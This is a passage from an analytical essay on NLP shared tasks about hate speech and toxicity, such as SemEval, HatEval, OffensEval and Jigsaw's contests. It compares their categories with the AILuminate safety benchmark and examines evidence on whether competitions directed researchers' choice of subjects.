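| One aspect of safety, such as flattery of users | 25 |
| Moral and social values | 23 |
| Other | 10 |

Bias is the clearest overlap with the older contests, and 14 of the 25 datasets published up to 2021 were mainly about it. But individual research groups made the first of these, WinoBias and Winogender. The datasets from public competitions that the review mentions all came from contests in attacking models. About half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them.

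Developers still measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on Perspective's scores, and reported results on it for 3 of the 29 leading models in the review. Röttger and colleagues consider such sentence-completion tests unrealistic for today's chatbots.

The review leaves out datasets on factual accuracy unless they relate directly to safety, so hallucination, SemEval's main subject in model output, mostly falls outside its definition of safety. The contests covered more languages than most of the review's 144 datasets, 113 of which were only in English. Mu-SHROOM covered 14 languages and the polarisation task covered 22.

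AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association. An open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, agreed on its 12 hazard categories, and three paid suppliers then wrote 24,000 prompts (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025). The table compares the categories with the closest competitions.

| AILuminate category | Closest competition | What that competition measured |
|---|---|---|
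| Hate | HatEval, HaSpeeDe | Hatred in users' posts |
| Violent and nonviolent crimes (two categories) | Jigsaw 2018, EDOS | Threats |
| Sex-related crimes | AMI | Sexual harassment of women in tweets |
| Child sexual exploitation | PAN 2012 | Adults who approach children in chats |
| Suicide and self-harm | eRisk | Signs of risk in users' posts |
| Privacy | SemEval-2025 Task 4 | Removal of personal data from a model |
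| Defamation | CheckThat!, SHROOM | Falsehood, not harm to a reputation |
| Sexual content | Jigsaw 2018 | Obscene language |
| Indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, specialised advice (three categories) | None in the table above | – |

Even when a competition and an AILuminate category have similar names, they usually measure different things. eRisk's systems try to identify people in danger, while AILuminate's evaluators check whether a chatbot encourages such people to self-harm. Only "hate" is nearly the same concept in both, and it could have come from laws and platform rules just as well as from the competitions. AILuminate's definition of hate doesn't cover demeaning people for their politics or profession, so a chatbot that said "Greens are vermin" would pass under this category.

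Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen, two of the researchers behind HateCheck, also worked on AILuminate. Three raters judged each sample response used to train AILuminate's chatbot-grading models, and the majority decided the label, much as in OffensEval.

Like the contests, the benchmark also uses short texts. Each test is one prompt and one reply, and MLCommons says this excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, "such as bias". That reason is not entirely convincing, because a group within MLCommons has been working on a bias test with single prompts. It compares the tone of a model's replies to two prompts that differ only in gender, similar to the SemEval-2018 sentence pairs. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also mentions work on tests for AI agents, whose harmful actions may take many steps.

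A benchmark has little effect if developers ignore it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that safety benchmarks have expanded, but results for the most advanced models on responsible AI benchmarks are still rare.

Neither kind of test fully covers some dangerous output, such as inaccurate medical advice. Ghosh and colleagues told evaluators to judge medical advice only by whether it came with a disclaimer, not by whether it was accurate. A chatbot could recommend a harmful dose and still pass in that category if it told the user to ask a doctor. A SHROOM system might catch the wrong dose, but it would get no more credit for that than for catching a wrong date.

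## How far competitions directed research effort

Insults and hate speech have been the subject of many competitions and a large research literature. The competitions may have drawn researchers to these harms, or organisers may have picked subjects that researchers already cared about. Both groups may also have preferred harms that are easy to label. Participation figures, a survey and the dates of early datasets help separate these explanations, though none of them measures the effect of competitions directly.

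### The rise in participation at SemEval

Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020), in *What is SemEval evaluating?*, analysed 96 SemEval tasks from 2012 to 2019. They counted each team once for every task in which it submitted results. The total rose from 62 in 2012 to 646 in 2019, and more than doubled in the final year.

The researchers sorted the tasks into six groups, including sentiment analysis, the recognition of opinions and emotions in text. Some of the figures in the table were calculated from the researchers' totals and percentages.

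| Year | Teams in sentiment tasks | Teams in all other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88 | 132 | 220 |
| 2018 | 167 | 115 | 282 |
| 2019 | 542 | 104 | 646 |

The sentiment group included both of SemEval's 2019 competitions on abuse, HatEval and OffensEval. Wysocki and colleagues mention HatEval in their discussion of sentiment systems. OffensEval must also have been in the group, because it had 115 teams, and all the other groups combined had 104.

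HatEval and OffensEval together had 189 teams, or 29% of all the teams at SemEval that year. The other two sentiment tasks, probably the two that SemEval listed in the same part of its programme, had 353, and neither was about abuse. Even without HatEval and OffensEval, the sentiment group would have more than doubled in a year, so whatever caused the growth was not specific to harmful language.

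The popular tasks don't seem to have drawn many teams away from other SemEval tasks. Between 2017 and 2019, the sentiment group gained 454 teams, while the rest lost 28. Most of the growth must have come from newcomers or from teams that entered more tasks than before.

Wysocki and colleagues also compared tasks by output type, with text, scores, class labels and entities in one group and answers, programs, timelines and similar outputs in the other.

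| Period | Teams per task, simpler outputs | Teams per task, more complex outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| 2018–2019 | 43.5 | 7 |

They suggest that new machine learning tools were easy to apply to classification, which made classification tasks more attractive. The contrast is less solid than it looks because SemEval ran about a dozen tasks a year, and the team totals for 2018 and 2019 fit these averages only if two or three tasks had complex outputs. By the same arithmetic, the simpler tasks outside the sentiment group averaged about 14 teams, no more than simpler tasks in general had attracted before 2018. Some of those tasks required entities or other outputs harder to produce than a label, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that a simple output was not enough to make a task popular.

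Participation also overstates influence on later research. In 2018 and 2019, sentiment tasks had 76% of SemEval's teams. In 2019, their overview papers received 41% of the citations to SemEval overview papers from outside the workshop. Overview papers for semantic analysis tasks, which had far fewer teams, received 35%. The newest sentiment tasks had hardly had time to collect citations, but many of the teams that entered them may also never have returned to the subject.

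### Free data and a likely publication

A team that enters a shared task gets labelled data, a deadline and a place to publish. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, write that taking part "directly implies getting a paper accepted". They reviewed about 100 tasks from 2014 to 2016 at SemEval, EVALITA, CLEF and two other venues. Of the teams with no company members, 90% submitted a paper about their system, compared with at least 95% of teams with company members.

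This matters most to students and other newcomers, who need publications and may have no money for annotation. Wysocki and colleagues describe SemEval as partly a training ground for early-career researchers, and argue that this function was overshadowing its role in hard research problems. A yes-or-no task on tweets suits beginners because they can take a ready-made model, train a classifier on the organisers' examples and have a result to report. The team that won HatEval's English task used little more than this approach.

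These incentives make the number of papers a poor measure of interest in a harm. SemEval 2025 had about 30 papers per task. A task on hate speech can therefore add dozens of papers to the literature in one year, even if no participant works on hate speech again.

Nissim and colleagues call shared tasks "indisputably drivers of progress and interest", citing their growing popularity and the new tasks on neglected topics. The popularity is weak evidence that shared tasks drive interest, because it would also grow if organisers merely followed researchers' interests. The new tasks are better evidence, since few people were working on those topics before. However, Nissim and colleagues don't track whether research on any of the topics increased afterwards.

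Nissim and colleagues mainly argue that progress matters more than fairness between competitors. Companies had members in 20% of the teams, and those teams ranked higher on average. On a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, their average rank was 0.22 or 0.23, compared with 0.52 for other teams. Nissim and colleagues would let teams use any resource in the main competition if they share it afterwards, with a separate track for teams that won't share. Later researchers could then use the participants' systems and extra data as well as the organisers' labels, so a competition could affect their work even more.

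### What participants reported

In *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) consider shared tasks very effective at encouraging research in specialised areas, although they worry that competition encourages teams to hide their methods, leave out failures and prioritise the official score over practical use. They also note that high participation can indicate that a problem needs tackling or that researchers find it especially attractive. A popular task may therefore have drawn researchers to a problem, or it may have attracted them because they were already interested in it.

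Some of the same researchers then surveyed the field, receiving 175 responses between April and June 2017. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 167 of them. Most respondents had taken part in a shared task, and 65 had organised one.

| Opinion or habit | Share leaning towards it |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage | 81% |
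| I tend to report positive results rather than negative ones | 70% |
| I tend to tune my system to the score rather than to practical use | 66% |
| Some shared tasks have results that others can't replicate | 64% |

Forty percent of respondents said they always tuned their systems to the score, and several said they entered to do well. This is good evidence that organisers influence how participants work. In Jigsaw's 2019 contest, the winners likewise gave extra weight to comments about particular groups once the score rewarded it.

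The survey provides much less evidence on whether competitions change what people study. In the comments, most of those who described good experiences wrote that shared tasks encourage people to exchange ideas and data in an area, which motivates participants to research it further. One respondent described thinking about "how I can apply my hammers to this problem". A researcher with that attitude might work on whatever harm an organiser proposes, as long as it suits the available methods. But the researchers did not ask respondents whether they would have studied the same subject anyway. They also conducted the survey before the wave of competitions on abuse. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong views on shared tasks may be overrepresented.

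### What happened after the government evaluations

The American evaluations of the early 1990s show what can happen to a subject when its competitions end. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) studied them in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*. They started with about 13,000 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, and related organisations, and left out those from before 1980. A program grouped the papers into topics by their vocabulary, and two senior researchers named the 73 topics that made sense. For each year, the team counted the authors who had published in both topics of each pair, then looked for runs of years with similar patterns.

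One such run, from 1989 to 1994, coincided with the Message Understanding Conferences and with ATIS, an evaluation in which systems answered spoken questions about flights. Researchers largely stopped publishing on the topics of these evaluations after they ended.

Anderson and colleagues also looked at the 50 most prolific authors who had first appeared in the collection in 1989. Half were speech researchers, and 16 of these 25 never published at the society's conferences again after the evaluations. The other nine stayed, mainly by moving from speech towards other language topics.

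The field as a whole kept some of the benefit. The researchers measured how many authors from one three-year period also published in the next. This overlap rose sharply during the evaluations and then fell, but stayed above its earlier level.

This study is the best evidence here that organised evaluations can lead researchers to change subjects, and that many leave again when the evaluations stop. A major limitation is that it can't separate the effect of the competitions from the effect of DARPA's grants. DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend its workshops, and nobody could attend the Message Understanding Conferences without taking part in the evaluation. HatEval and OffensEval offered participants data and a publication but no research funding, so they probably had less influence on what researchers chose to study.

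### Concentration on a few datasets

Competitions could also direct research by supplying datasets that researchers later used. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how far machine learning researchers concentrate on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers and data, to study 26,691 papers in 133 research areas.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers in an area used *n* datasets *x*₁ to *x*ₙ times, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then:

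G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / [2*n*(*n* − 1)*x̄*]

G is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if an area has four datasets with 28, 4, 4 and 4 uses, G is 0.60. The median G across all areas was also 0.60 by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

Concentration grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis it did not clearly grow at all. Language researchers were also more likely to use data made for their own area. In the median language area, 27.4% of dataset use involved data made for other areas, compared with 71.9% in the median computer vision area.

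The general finding therefore applies only loosely to abusive language, where organisers made new data for many of the competitions. Koch and colleagues also didn't compare datasets from competitions with other datasets. A popular dataset can concentrate attention without a competition, as the 2017 Twitter dataset by Davidson's team did.

Koch and colleagues' results on who makes popular datasets may be more relevant. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses in the catalogue. They argue that a few wealthy organisations can shape a field's questions in this way, though they say their data can't prove it. Jigsaw fits this pattern, since its definition of toxicity spread through both its contests and the Perspective classifier.

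### What came before the first contest

The order of events is more informative about abusive language than any of these general studies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Gamergate harassment campaign begins |
| May 2016 | The European Commission and four companies present a code of conduct on hate speech |
| 2016 | Waseem and Hovy publish their tweets on racism and sexism |
| 2016 | The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw report on 115,737 labelled comments |
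| February 2017 | Jigsaw opens Perspective to other developers |
| 2017 | Davidson's team publishes its Twitter dataset |
| 2017 | Researchers hold the first Workshop on Abusive Language Online |
| 2017 | Germany passes the Network Enforcement Act |
| December 2017 | Jigsaw's first contest opens on Kaggle |
| 2018 | TRAC, GermEval, AMI and HaSpeeDe take place |
| 2019 | HatEval and OffensEval take place |

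By the time Jigsaw's first contest opened, researchers already had labelled data on toxicity, hate speech and sexism, and their own workshop, so competitions can't have started their interest in the subject. This early work wasn't only in English. The datasets that Wong reviewed include 5,836 German Facebook texts from a 2016 thesis and, from 2017, 32,000 Arabic comments from Al Jazeera's website and 713 Indonesian tweets.

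Competitions could still have increased research on abusive language. In 2019, HatEval and OffensEval together drew 189 entries, and all participants had to train and test their systems on the organisers' labels. Without the competitions, they are unlikely to have all chosen the same problems that year. Some would have worked on abuse with other data, and others, especially students, would probably have entered a different competition.

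Organisers also extended research to new languages. OffensEval added Danish and Greek in 2020, and papers on Danish and Greek offensive-language data appeared the same year. Marcos Zampieri, lead author of OffensEval's overview papers, co-wrote the Greek paper. The data were clearly connected to the competition, although the researchers might have labelled such texts without it. SemEval's 2026 task on polarisation is a similar case.

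The influence of competitions is easier to see in methods and labels than in topics. Researchers who adopt OffensEval's three levels sometimes give the competition as a reason, as a 2025 paper on offensive tweets does. Without OffensEval, they might still have studied offensive language, but they would have been very unlikely to divide it into the same three levels.

### Laws, platforms and easy labels

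Regulation plausibly explains some of the early interest. The organisers of HaSpeeDe cited the European code of conduct, and German politicians were debating online hatred while researchers prepared data. However, laws also tend to cover threats and defamation, which have had far fewer competitions than hate speech.

Platforms' needs explain Jigsaw's contests better than they explain academic competitions, because Jigsaw organised its contests itself. It chose the problem, supplied the comments and decided how entries were scored. If academic organisers had designed their competitions mainly for platforms, the test data would probably have looked more like a platform's ordinary traffic, which contains very few hateful posts.

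The results also seem to have had little use outside research. Wong's review found the field's most cited paper in only two policy documents. The review also rated the training data of 48 hate speech detection systems against eight principles for responsible language technology. The table shows three of them.

| Principle | What Wong looked for | Fully met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Published documentation | 81% | 0% |
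| Interrogation | Ways to challenge a system, such as a shared task | 52% | 13% |
| Accountability | Ethics approval, or a role for those affected in the design | 0% | 96% |

Only two of the systems, both from one project on replies to hate speech, clearly contributed to the communities that hate speech targets. Wong counts the use of shared tasks in a system's favour because they can expose its limits, but the ratings suggest that researchers rarely asked targeted groups what they needed.

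The review can't show that competitions caused this neglect. Wong doesn't compare data from competitions with other data, and the ratings are one researcher's judgments of what publications reported. Policy documents are also a narrow measure of use. Platforms run their own detection systems and have no reason to cite the research behind them, and Perspective was heavily used.

Ease of classification is a better explanation than regulation for why the same kind of task appeared in so many languages. It also fits the growth of the other sentiment tasks in 2019, which had nothing to do with hate speech laws. But it doesn't explain why organisers chose abuse from the many things annotators can label in a tweet. Public concern and the earlier datasets are more convincing explanations for that choice.

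These explanations can all be partly true because they explain different things. Public events and earlier research gave people a reason to study online abuse. Cheap annotation and ready-made tools made it practical to run a competition on the subject, which then brought in newcomers and gave them common labels and scores.

### Interest since SemEval changed its subjects

The task titles in SemEval's recent programmes no longer include hate speech or toxicity, which gives a rough test of how much one series matters. If SemEval had been the main thing sustaining interest in these subjects, participation elsewhere should have fallen.

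Participation did not fall, at least in the series with published figures. EXIST had slightly more teams in 2026 than in 2025, and the computational ethics track was the most popular at EVALITA 2026.

But these figures don't show that researchers would carry on without any competitions. Researchers could still enter several contests on abuse in 2026, whereas the speech researchers of the 1990s lost their evaluations and much of the funding that came with them.

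### A comparison that could settle more

A better test would compare a harm that received a competition with a similar one that did not. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the yearly number of papers on the first harm before and after its competition, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the numbers for the second harm in the same years. The estimated effect is:

effect = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) − (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

Suppose papers on a harm with a competition rise from 40 to 100 a year, while papers on a similar harm without one rise from 40 to 70. The competition's estimated effect is 30 extra papers a year. If 25 of those only describe systems entered in the competition, just 5 suggest wider interest. A researcher would therefore have to separate the two kinds of paper and follow the participants for several years to see who kept working on the subject. Wong's search for "hate speech" in the ACL's online archive returned 6,570 results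 in June 2024, but that total doesn't distinguish competition papers from others.

The calculation assumes that research on both harms would have grown equally without the competition. That is a strong assumption, since organisers tend to propose subjects that are already becoming popular. SemEval's rejected proposals might provide the fairest comparison, because each covered a subject that somebody cared about enough to plan a task, and some of the proposers presumably published their data anyway.
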